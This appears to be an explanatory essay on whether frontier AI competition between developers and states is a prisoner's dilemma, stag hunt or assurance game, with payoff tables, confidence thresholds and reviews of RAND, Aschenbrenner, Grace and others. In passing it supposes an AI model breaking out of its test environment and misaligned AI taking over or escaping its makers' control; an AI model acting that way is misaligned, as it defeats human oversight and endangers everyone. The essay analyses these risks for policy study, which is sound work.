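# Whether frontier AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or an assurance game

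## Five games two rival developers might be playing

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day. Many people in those companies and in government expect the systems to bring great wealth and power to whoever leads, and some of them also worry that the systems could cause an irreversible disaster. A common explanation of why developers might not slow down at a sign of danger is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like everyone to hold back but does better by pressing on whatever the others do. Other writers think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which a developer would gladly hold back if it could count on its rivals to do the same.

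The choice of model matters for policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs enforcement because every party gains by breaking it. In an assurance game, each party wants to keep the agreement as long as it believes the others are keeping it, and the hard part is finding out whether they are.

### One warning sign, two developers

Take two developers, A and B, of roughly equal strength, each training its next model. A safety test turns up a warning sign, say a model that breaks out of its test environment, and both firms read the report. Each must now decide whether to *restrain*, which means holding back, or to *race*, which means continuing at full speed. Neither will know the other's decision when it makes its own. That leaves four possible outcomes, and game theorists have a letter for what each is worth to A:

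- R, the reward: both restrain. Nobody gains ground, and the engineers get time to find out what went wrong.
- T, the temptation: A races while B restrains. A pulls ahead and runs whatever danger comes with continuing.
- S, the sucker's payoff: A restrains while B races. A falls behind, and an accident at B may hurt it anyway.
- P, the punishment: both race, and neither gains much on the other.

(The names suit the prisoner's dilemma best. In an assurance game nobody finds T tempting.)

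Two questions about A's preferences are enough to sort most of the games. Would A race if B restrained? It would if T is better than R. Would A race if B raced? It would if P is better than S. Supposing that B's preferences mirror A's, the answers give this:

| Game | Race if the rival restrains? | Race if the rival races? | Ranking, best to worst | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | yes | yes | T, R, P, S | both race |
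| Deadlock | yes | yes | T, P, R, S | both race |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | no | yes | R, T, P, S | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | yes | no | T, R, S, P | one races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | no | no | R, then T and S in either order, then P | both restrain |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is a dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the rival does, so two sensible developers both race and end up with P, although both would have preferred R. In deadlock, both also race, but they prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. In harmony, restraint is dominant, so both hold back without needing to trust each other.

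The assurance game and chicken have no dominant strategy. In an assurance game, A's best choice is to copy B, so there are two equilibria, one of them worse for everyone. In chicken, A's best choice is to do the opposite of B. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves is humiliated, but a collision is worse.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, warned against reaching for the famous games too soon. He cited the medical rule that a doctor who hears hoofbeats should think of horses before zebras. An analyst who sees conflict should likewise suspect deadlock first, and one who sees cooperation should suspect harmony first. Two AI firms that keep racing after a warning sign may be in a prisoner's dilemma. They may also be in deadlock, because both think the prize outweighs the danger, or in an assurance game where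 neither expects the other to stop. These cases look alike from the outside, so racing alone doesn't show which game the developers are in.

### How much trust restraint requires

The ranking of the outcomes determines which game the developers are playing. Oye held that, in theory, only this ranking affects the chance of cooperation in a game played once, not the sizes of the payoffs. That is right for any game with a dominant strategy but too strong for the assurance game, where A has to act on a guess about B and could lose a little or a lot by guessing wrong.

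Write p for the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. On average restraining is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to A, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraining is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what A throws away by racing against a rival that held back. P − S is what A loses by holding back against a rival that raced. Solving for p gives

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

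The fraction on the right is the *confidence threshold*, the lowest probability of B's restraint at which A should restrain too. It depends only on the ratio between the two differences, so absolute values for a catastrophe or a victory are unnecessary. The ratio itself is still hard to estimate.

The philosopher Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, supplied a convenient set of numbers. A hunter who helps to bring down a deer gets 4, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who waits for the deer alone gets nothing. With restraint in place of the deer and racing in place of the hare, the payoffs (A's first) are:

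| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The threshold is (3 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (3 − 0)), or three quarters. A should race unless it is more than 75% sure that B will show restraint, even though both sides like mutual restraint best. If A has no idea what B will do and gives each choice a 50% chance, restraining is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 3. Game theorists call racing *risk-dominant* here, which in a symmetric game like this one means that the threshold is above one half. Mutual restraint is still *payoff-dominant*, meaning that it is the better equilibrium for both. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* credits both terms to a 1988 book by Harsanyi and Selten.

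Now suppose that racing is worth only 1, perhaps because the warning sign was frightening. The ranking is unchanged, so this is still an assurance game, but the threshold drops to (1 − 0) / ((4 − 1) + (1 − 0)), or one quarter. Restraint is now risk-dominant. A developer that sees a one-in-three chance of its rival holding back should hold back too, whereas before it needed to be more than 75% sure.

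Applying the same inequality to the other games shows why it matters which one the developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so restraint is never the better choice, even if A is certain that B will restrain. In chicken, both differences are negative and the inequality reverses, so A should restrain only if p is *below* the fraction. The surer A is that B will hold back, the more attractive racing becomes. A public promise to hold back, which makes mutual restraint more likely in an assurance game, would therefore encourage the rival to race in chicken.

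Anything that lowers the threshold or raises p makes restraint more likely in an assurance game. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) identified the same conditions, without the formula, for states deciding whether to arm. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when the gains from mutual cooperation rise (a higher R), the harm from cooperating alone falls (a higher S), the gains from exploiting the other side fall (a lower T), the harm from mutual hostility rises (a lower P), or each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate.

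Jervis thought that fear of the sucker's payoff was the main obstacle to cooperation. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to chase the hare even if he loves venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated has more room to wait and see. His example was the American quarrel over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead in the weapon, while supporters thought that such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. The two camps disagreed about how bad the sucker's payoff would be, and much of the present argument over AI is a similar disagreement.

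### Where the games come from

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in early 1950 Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later made up the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. In the story, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, but if both inform, both get a heavier sentence than if both had kept quiet.

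The stag hunt is older. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in his *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, imagined early humans surrounding a deer. Each knew that he had to stay at his post, but each would have run after a hare that came within reach. Skyrms pointed out that Rousseau never says what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer. In a passage that the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* quotes, Rousseau adds that the hunter with his hare would have cared very little about his companions' loss. If a hare was worth more to him than his share of the deer, the game was deadlock, and the hunters had no common interest in the deer. The modern stag hunt is defined so that a share of the deer is worth more. Stories about AI races usually also leave out how much each outcome is worth to the developers, and the author supplies those values by choosing a game.

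The word "assurance" comes from the economics of saving. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, used two games with many players to ask how much a society should save for the future. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, summarizes both. In the "isolation paradox", each person does better by not contributing, whatever the rest do, although all would prefer that everyone contribute. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The "assurance problem" differs only in that a person who knows that *everyone* else will contribute wants to contribute too. Universal contribution is then an equilibrium, but people lack assurance that the others will contribute.

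Kenneth Waltz brought the stag hunt into the study of international politics. As Oye notes, he borrowed Rousseau's parable to illustrate why states fail to realise common interests when no authority stands above them. Jervis later used it to explain the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In his version, a state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while others are not, then an arms race, and last being disarmed among armed neighbours. He contrasted this with the prisoner's dilemma, where states have offensive as well as defensive reasons to arm and so, roughly speaking, defect out of greed as well as fear.

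Jervis reproduced a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan to show that officials do think in rankings. Its writer weighed what would happen if only Britain built (T), if only Russia built, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither built (R). An official who leaves out R cannot tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, because the two differ in whether R is better than T.

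Skyrms wanted philosophers to treat the stag hunt, rather than the prisoner's dilemma, as the basic model of the social contract. He showed that a prisoner's dilemma can itself become a stag hunt when the same players repeat it. He was not especially optimistic, because mutual hare-hunting is also an equilibrium, and to leave it each hunter must change his mind about what the others will do. He noted that the standard theory of rational choice does not explain how that change happens.

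Specialists distinguish "stag hunt" from "assurance game", though they don't all draw the line in the same place. *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation* (Bruns and Kimmich, 2021) ranks mutual cooperation best and lone cooperation worst in both games, but orders the two middle outcomes differently. A player who defects prefers that the other cooperate in the stag hunt, but that the other also defect in the assurance game. A developer that has decided to race has no obvious reason to want its rival to race too, so the stag-hunt ranking seems the natural one for AI. Other authors reserve "stag hunt" for games in which defection (hunting the hare) is risk-dominant. Writers on AI mostly ignore these distinctions and use both names, along with "trust dilemma", for any game in which each side will show restraint as long as it expects the other to. Little is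 lost, because their argument depends on that shared feature.

Confusing an assurance game with harmony is a more serious mistake. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an early attempt to apply these games to the United States and China, calls cooperation the dominant strategy in a stag hunt. But in the essay's table of ranks, a player facing a defector gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so cooperation cannot be dominant. The essay's worked example of a stag hunt then uses payoffs that make cooperating better for each country even against a defector, so the game is actually harmony. A government that believed those numbers would see no need to check what the other side was doing.

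### Firms, states and more than two players

The players may be firms or states, and firms could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in an assurance game, or the other way round. Two American companies answer to a government that could bind them both, but states have no such authority above them, which is the condition Jervis and Oye were writing about. The payoffs also differ, since the sucker's payoff may be lost customers or bankruptcy for a firm and military inferiority for a state.

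The two sides of a contest may also rank the outcomes differently. Oye noted that if either side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, an agreement to cooperate offers no mutual gain, however much the other side wants one.

Verbal descriptions seldom settle how the players rank the outcomes. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 1,612 entries in a repository of AI risks with six standard games. The model classified 604 of them as involving real strategic interaction, and those fitted three games each on average. The matching was generous by design, so that average probably overstates the ambiguity. Still, *GT-HARMBENCH* lists capability races under the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices under the stag hunt, and a developer deciding how to respond to a warning sign is involved in both at once.

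Cooperation in an assurance game gets harder as the number of players grows. Skyrms traces this point to David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose one defector is enough to spoil everyone's restraint, so that A should hold back only if the chance that all its rivals will do so is above three quarters, the threshold in the matrix above. Suppose also that A thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest. With one rival, A should hold back. With two, the chance that both hold back is 81%, which is still enough. With three, it is about 73%, and A should race, although it trusts each rival as much as before. Real developers watch one another, so their choices would hardly be independent, and one developer's doubts could spread to all the others.

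## The case that it is a prisoner's dilemma

People who argue against holding back usually say that the rival will go ahead anyway, so whoever stops gives up the prize and removes little of the danger. They seldom put this in terms of payoffs. In September 2026 two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that a ban would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". Soon after the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe, the think tank's president had written in *Banning AI Superintelligence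 Would Be a Historic Mistake* that a ban would not make the United States safer (Castro, 2025).

Castro also thinks that the calls for a ban rest on speculation and that advanced AI will bring large benefits. Someone who believed only this would want to continue even if every other country agreed to stop, and would not need a prisoner's dilemma to justify doing so.

In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race whether or not B did. The claim that B will go ahead anyway isn't enough to establish this, because A would also race against a racing rival in an assurance game. A would also have to prefer racing even if it were certain that B had stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the racing view in order to attack it, and gives it the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone.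 Yet one of the four assumptions it attributes to holders of that view is that somebody else is racing or soon will be, which would be unnecessary in a true prisoner's dilemma.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes both halves of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He first argues that the leader would gain a decisive military advantage. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 dead, against tens of thousands of Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If AI systems take over AI research and speed it up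 enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He even expects that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces without serious losses.

He then argues that China can compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He fears a Chinese victory because a dictator with an obedient robotic army and police force might never lose power.

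An international safety treaty "seems fanciful" to him. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear an accident will also understand that if it falls a few months behind, it may never catch up, so its temptation to race grows with its fear of an accident. Any agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. He blames "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. The incentive makes racing while others hold back (T) better than mutual restraint (R), and the fear makes racing alongside others (P) better than holding back alone (S). These correspond to Jervis's greed and fear, which together make a prisoner's dilemma.

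Aschenbrenner thinks the leader may have to pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, and he wants the United States to have a long enough lead to "cash in" part of it. A country two years ahead can pause for six months and still come first, so a long lead raises S, the payoff to restraining alone. His dilemma therefore applies to rivals who are close together. By September 2026 the United States and China were fairly close. Mint's *America versus China* cited a Mozilla report that put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, 4.4 months behind the top American proprietary models.

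### The same argument for firms

Companies face a commercial version of the problem. Rodriguez (2026) argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that each week a company holds back lets rivals release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. She said no company would want to slow down first, even if all of them believed that a slowdown would make AI safer. The stock market adds to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when their chief executives backed a slower pace in September 2026, and share prices fell sharply, according to World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* (roughly, "AI's prisoner's dilemma can rely only on tacit understanding and mutual trust").

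Rodriguez expects a company that pauses alone to fall further behind once AI runs the research. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do all the research, thousands of copies working around the clock might make several months of progress in that time, and the gap would keep growing. OpenAI says its agents already put in about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Rodriguez concludes that someone has to set rules for all the companies at once, which is what would be needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

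One piece of her evidence fits an assurance game better. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that would benefit from weaker safeguards whatever its competitors did would not wait for one of them to act first. The clause may be mere public relations, but if it is sincere, OpenAI's choice depends on what its competitors do.

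### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the argument into a model simple enough to check by hand. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

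The players are two countries that direct their own companies. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between restraining (a baseline pace) and racing (an accelerated pace that neglects risk reduction). One country will develop AGI first and get a payoff W, while the other gets L (A and B in the paper). If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the country that restrained still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either races, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from uncontrolled AI, misuse for weapons of mass destruction, or war between great powers.

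The table gives one country's expected payoffs and two examples in which W is 100, L is 20 and x is 0.2. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | (W + L)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − x)W + xL − c | 74 | 44 |
| Both race (P) | (W + L)/2 − c | 50 | 20 |
| It restrains alone (S) | xW + (1 − x)L − c | 26 | −4 |

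Racing against a rival that restrains raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(W − L), the racing gain, which here is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the racing gain is larger than c, T is better than R and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

So an enormous prize creates a prisoner's dilemma only if racing improves the odds of winning it enough. Because x cannot fall below zero, the racing gain is never more than half of W − L. If c is larger than the racing gain, the game is an assurance game, however valuable victory may be. With these payoffs, the confidence threshold simplifies to the racing gain divided by c. In the right-hand column, a country should restrain if it is more than 60% sure that the other will.

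If the rival races, P exceeds S by exactly the racing gain, however large the cost of catastrophe, c, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. The model therefore can't be evidence that a rival's progress makes one's own restraint pointless, since that claim is built into it.

The authors acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose the danger from one racer lowers payoffs by 10 and the danger from two lowers them by 40. Joining a rival in the race still raises a country's payoff by 24 through better odds, but the added danger lowers it by 30. P falls to 20 while S stays at 26, so the prisoner's dilemma in the first column becomes chicken.

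The danger a second racer adds depends on how catastrophes happen. If each racer has an independent 10% chance of causing one, two racers have a 19% chance between them, and either could remove nearly half the danger by stopping. If all the danger comes from whichever system arrives first, stopping achieves less, because the rival in the example would have an 80% chance of coming first anyway.

### When the countries choose more than once

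Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating in later rounds. Here the threat is weaker, because AGI could arrive and end the game before the punishment happens.

In one strategy that the authors examine, both countries restrain until one of them races, and from then on both race. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. If the returns that the countries earn along the way are the same at either pace, the condition for lasting restraint reduces to

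c > h × racing gain.

A country that cheats has better odds for only one round, until the other responds, and the prize may not be decided in that round. Call the chance that it is h. With a cost of 10 and a racing gain of 24, restraint fails when the countries choose only once. If they choose repeatedly and h is 10%, h times the gain is only 2.4, which is less than the cost, so restraint can last. If h is 50%, the product is 12 and restraint fails again. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout is, in effect, that h will be high when it matters most.

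The paper also finds that restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided mutual restraint earns more than mutual racing before AGI arrives.

To escape the dilemma in their model, the United States and China would first both have to judge that the catastrophic risk is greater than the first-mover advantage. They would then need ways to verify each other's conduct, because in every version of the model a country that expects its rival to race wants to race as well. Verification matters even more in the repeated game, because a country can punish only the cheating it detects.

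### Sabotage as the equilibrium

A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a bleaker result. The players are again the United States and China, but defecting means sabotaging the other side. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so both countries sabotage each other. In the letters used above, T is the payoff from sabotaging a rival that cooperates, and S is the payoff from cooperating and being sabotaged. Slowing development would not be enough to escape this dilemma, since a country could slow its own programme and still sabotage the other's.

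Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes competition fiercer. By contrast, repeated play can sustain cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model. The threat of later punishment deters a country only if it expects that others will still be able to punish it, and a country about to acquire a wonder weapon or strike first may not expect that.

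Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and proliferation. He means cooperation on nonproliferation (keeping the technology from spreading), which is narrower than a joint slowdown. In both RAND papers, the dilemma ends when a shared danger is large enough to outweigh the advantage of defecting.

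### What the view has to assume

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the accident risk is low compared with the racing gain. The prize has to be large, and the loser has to be unable to get most of it. Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* in 2026, thinks that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this view to the period after ChatGPT's release, when the idea became popular in Washington that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. If the loser could instead catch up within a year or two, L would be close to W and the racing gain would be small.

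The view also assumes that nobody can enforce a deal. Enforcement would change the payoffs. In the example with a cost of 10, a penalty of 15 for racing would lower T from 74 to 59, just below R, and produce an assurance game. A penalty of 25 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other country did. But racing would be hard to detect. Missiles and silos are hard to hide, as the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI* points out, but most of what AI needs fits inside ordinary-looking data centres.

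Some people who want to beat China treat this as a practical obstacle that might be overcome. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but also that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". If appropriate verification were possible, he said, "then maybe there could be a deal". Suspicion of motives is another obstacle. According to World Journal, Chinese officials rejected the September 2026 proposals as a delaying tactic by the American AI giants.

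Even an enforceable deal between the leaders might leave out developers who would carry on. If open-weight models are only 4.4 months behind, outsiders could reach the leaders' present level during a six-month pause, assuming they kept up their pace. But some of them rely on distillation, training their models on the outputs of the leaders' better ones. The more they depend on it, the more a pause at the frontier would slow them too.

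### Whether its holders believe their own numbers

Many people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma also say it could end in human extinction, and critics reply that these beliefs conflict. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. The nuclear arms race, the usual comparison, lacks this problem in its simplest form. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models it as a game in which building nuclear weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and building them alone also transfers 2 from its rival. The payoffs are then 1 for building alone (T), 0 if neither builds (R), −1 if both build (P) and −2 if only the rival builds (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma, but no outcome destroys both countries. If racing alone might destroy the racer, T can fall below R. Some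 AI executives have publicly given risk estimates that are hard to reconcile with T being the highest payoff.

Some defenders of the prisoner's dilemma view accept that the danger is high. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. That fear explains why neither would stop alone, but not why either would carry on if it were sure the other had stopped.

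A better answer is that the decision-makers may not share the high risk estimates. Banyan Hill reports that President Trump, when asked whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, answered, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about failing to win. In the same month he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). A player's choice depends on its own beliefs, so a critic cannot show that a prisoner's dilemma is really an assurance game by citing probabilities that the player rejects.

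This answer does not support a prisoner's dilemma, however, if the president sees no danger at all. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing by exactly c. A president who sees no danger sets c at zero, so in his view he has nothing to gain from a joint slowdown. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if he fears an accident enough to want everyone to stop, but not enough to stop when others do.

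Both countries can still end up racing if only one of them discounts the danger. Suppose China's leaders feared a catastrophe enough to prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, while the American president intended to race whatever China did. If China's leaders knew this, and if their own racing added little to the danger, they would race too.

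## The case that it is a stag hunt or assurance game

Writers who reject the prisoner's dilemma argue that a developer that wins a race to superintelligence, unlike a country that wins an ordinary arms race, might not get what it was racing for. It might lose control of the superintelligence and be destroyed along with its rivals. If a catastrophe would hurt the developer that caused it as badly as everyone else, racing alone may be worse for that developer than mutual restraint. No developer would then want to break a pause that the others were keeping.

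### Grace's three races

Katja Grace made the point with three small games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In the arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. In the suicide race, if either player builds, both lose 10, and each builder loses another 1. The third game is equally likely to have the payoffs of the first or the second.

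| | Arms race | Suicide race | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One builds alone (T) | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build (P) | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only the rival builds (S) | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. The suicide race is a harmony game, because building leaves a player worse off by 1 even if the other has already built. The third game is an assurance game, because a player should do whatever the other does. Grace admits she made up the numbers, and concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

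In her third game, though, the formula for the confidence threshold implies that a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Neither player is tempted to build alone, but losing to a rival is as bad as extinction, so holding back is still risky.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) answers the usual objection, that developers are obviously racing, by suggesting that the race may be a mistake. It imagines cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. In an earlier essay for Time, Grace noted that the payoffs also depend on who is choosing. Most people have little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may have a lot.

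### A model with four numbers

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, expresses the argument as a formula. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it first and keeps control gets W, and its rival gets L. The builder loses control with probability k, in which case both sides get −D. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first.

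A side that races alone wins safely with probability 1 − k and otherwise suffers the catastrophe. The other cases follow in the same way:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − k)W − kD
- P = (1 − k)(W + L)/2 − kD
- S = (1 − k)L − kD

The temptation to race alone disappears when T falls below R, that is, when (1 − k)W < kD. Solving for k gives

k > W / (W + D).

k has to be above 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, above 10% if it is nine times as bad, and above 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

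This example uses W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9. The nine-to-one ratio and the assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good come from the post. The payoffs and confidence thresholds below are calculated from the post's formulas and do not appear in it.

| | k = 5% | k = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both race (P) | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It restrains alone (S) | −1.4 | −2.6 |
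| Game | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |
| Confidence threshold | none: always race | 44% |

At k = 12% the game is already a stag hunt, but a side should restrain only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will too. Racing remains the safer choice until k reaches about 18%.

The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but in Ash's view building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thought restraint made no sense unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. The formula supports him only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. Deterrence also doesn't require retaliation, because a lone racer is deterred by what its own system might do to it. The post compares this to the wartime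 fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If that risk had been high enough, rival bomb programmes would have been in a stag hunt too.

### What fear of losing changes

L does not appear in the dividing line. A side whose rival has stopped can't lose to it, so however terrible defeat would be, it gives that side no reason to race alone. Ash's worry about losing therefore never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as the post points out. It does affect how much assurance each side needs. With W, D and a 20% risk as before, the same arithmetic gives:

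| Value of losing (L) | T | P | S | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 | 17% |
| −1 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 44% |
| −4 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 | 67% |

Two American officials could both prefer a joint pause to every other outcome and still need different odds of Chinese restraint before pausing. An official who expects to share in the benefits of a safe Chinese system should pause even if there is only a one-in-five chance that China will, but one who expects to live under a dictatorship if China wins should race even if China is more likely than not to pause.

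At low risk, however, the game can become deadlock if neither side minds losing much. With L = +0.5 and k = 5%, mutual racing is worth about 0.26 to each side, more than mutual restraint, so neither would gain from a deal to stop. Bitter enemies facing the same risk would both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

### The racing argument turned against itself

None of this shows that k is high enough. Katzke and Futerman try to show that it is, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first.

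On those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Three things could prevent an attack, but each undermines the case for racing. Rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing either. The United States might keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

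Losing control of an AI system would also be worse under these assumptions, because a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. The advantage would probably be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

Even a controlled system would put enormous power in the hands of the few people who ran it. An American victory might then end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. In the model, this danger lowers W, the value of victory. If W were halved, the dividing line in the example would fall from 10% to about 5%.

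Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that anyone who expects a bigger prize should also expect more danger, but they don't show that the danger grows faster than the prize. A reader who starts with a very low k could accept their argument and still conclude that frontier AI development is a prisoner's dilemma.

They also underestimate how much trust restraint would require. Their payoff table gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone, which implies that a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. (This assumes that the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. If the row player's comes first, as is usual, the game is harmony, in which restraint is better whatever the rival does.) But they also imagine an America that sees a 10% chance of losing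 control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

They argue that this critical probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so verification could be "far from perfect". That is true if the gap widens because a catastrophe has become worse or more likely, but not if it widens because losing has become worse. In the example, lowering L from −1 to −4 widens the gap from 1.8 to 3.0 but raises the critical probability from 44% to 67%.

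### More dangers, and a smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to raise k by counting more ways things could go wrong. Besides takeover by misaligned AI, they list misuse of an aligned system, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. They stress that these rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Five independent dangers of 5% each would give a total risk of about 23%, which is past the dividing line in the example, though none would cross it alone. The total should include only dangers that restraint would prevent, and some of those listed could arrive long after the first AGI.

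They derive their own payoffs from the racing view's prisoner's dilemma. They cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Racing alone now ties with mutual restraint at 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but the two changes don't quite produce an assurance game, because racing is still better against a racer and no worse against a rival that holds back. A self-interested player with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race.

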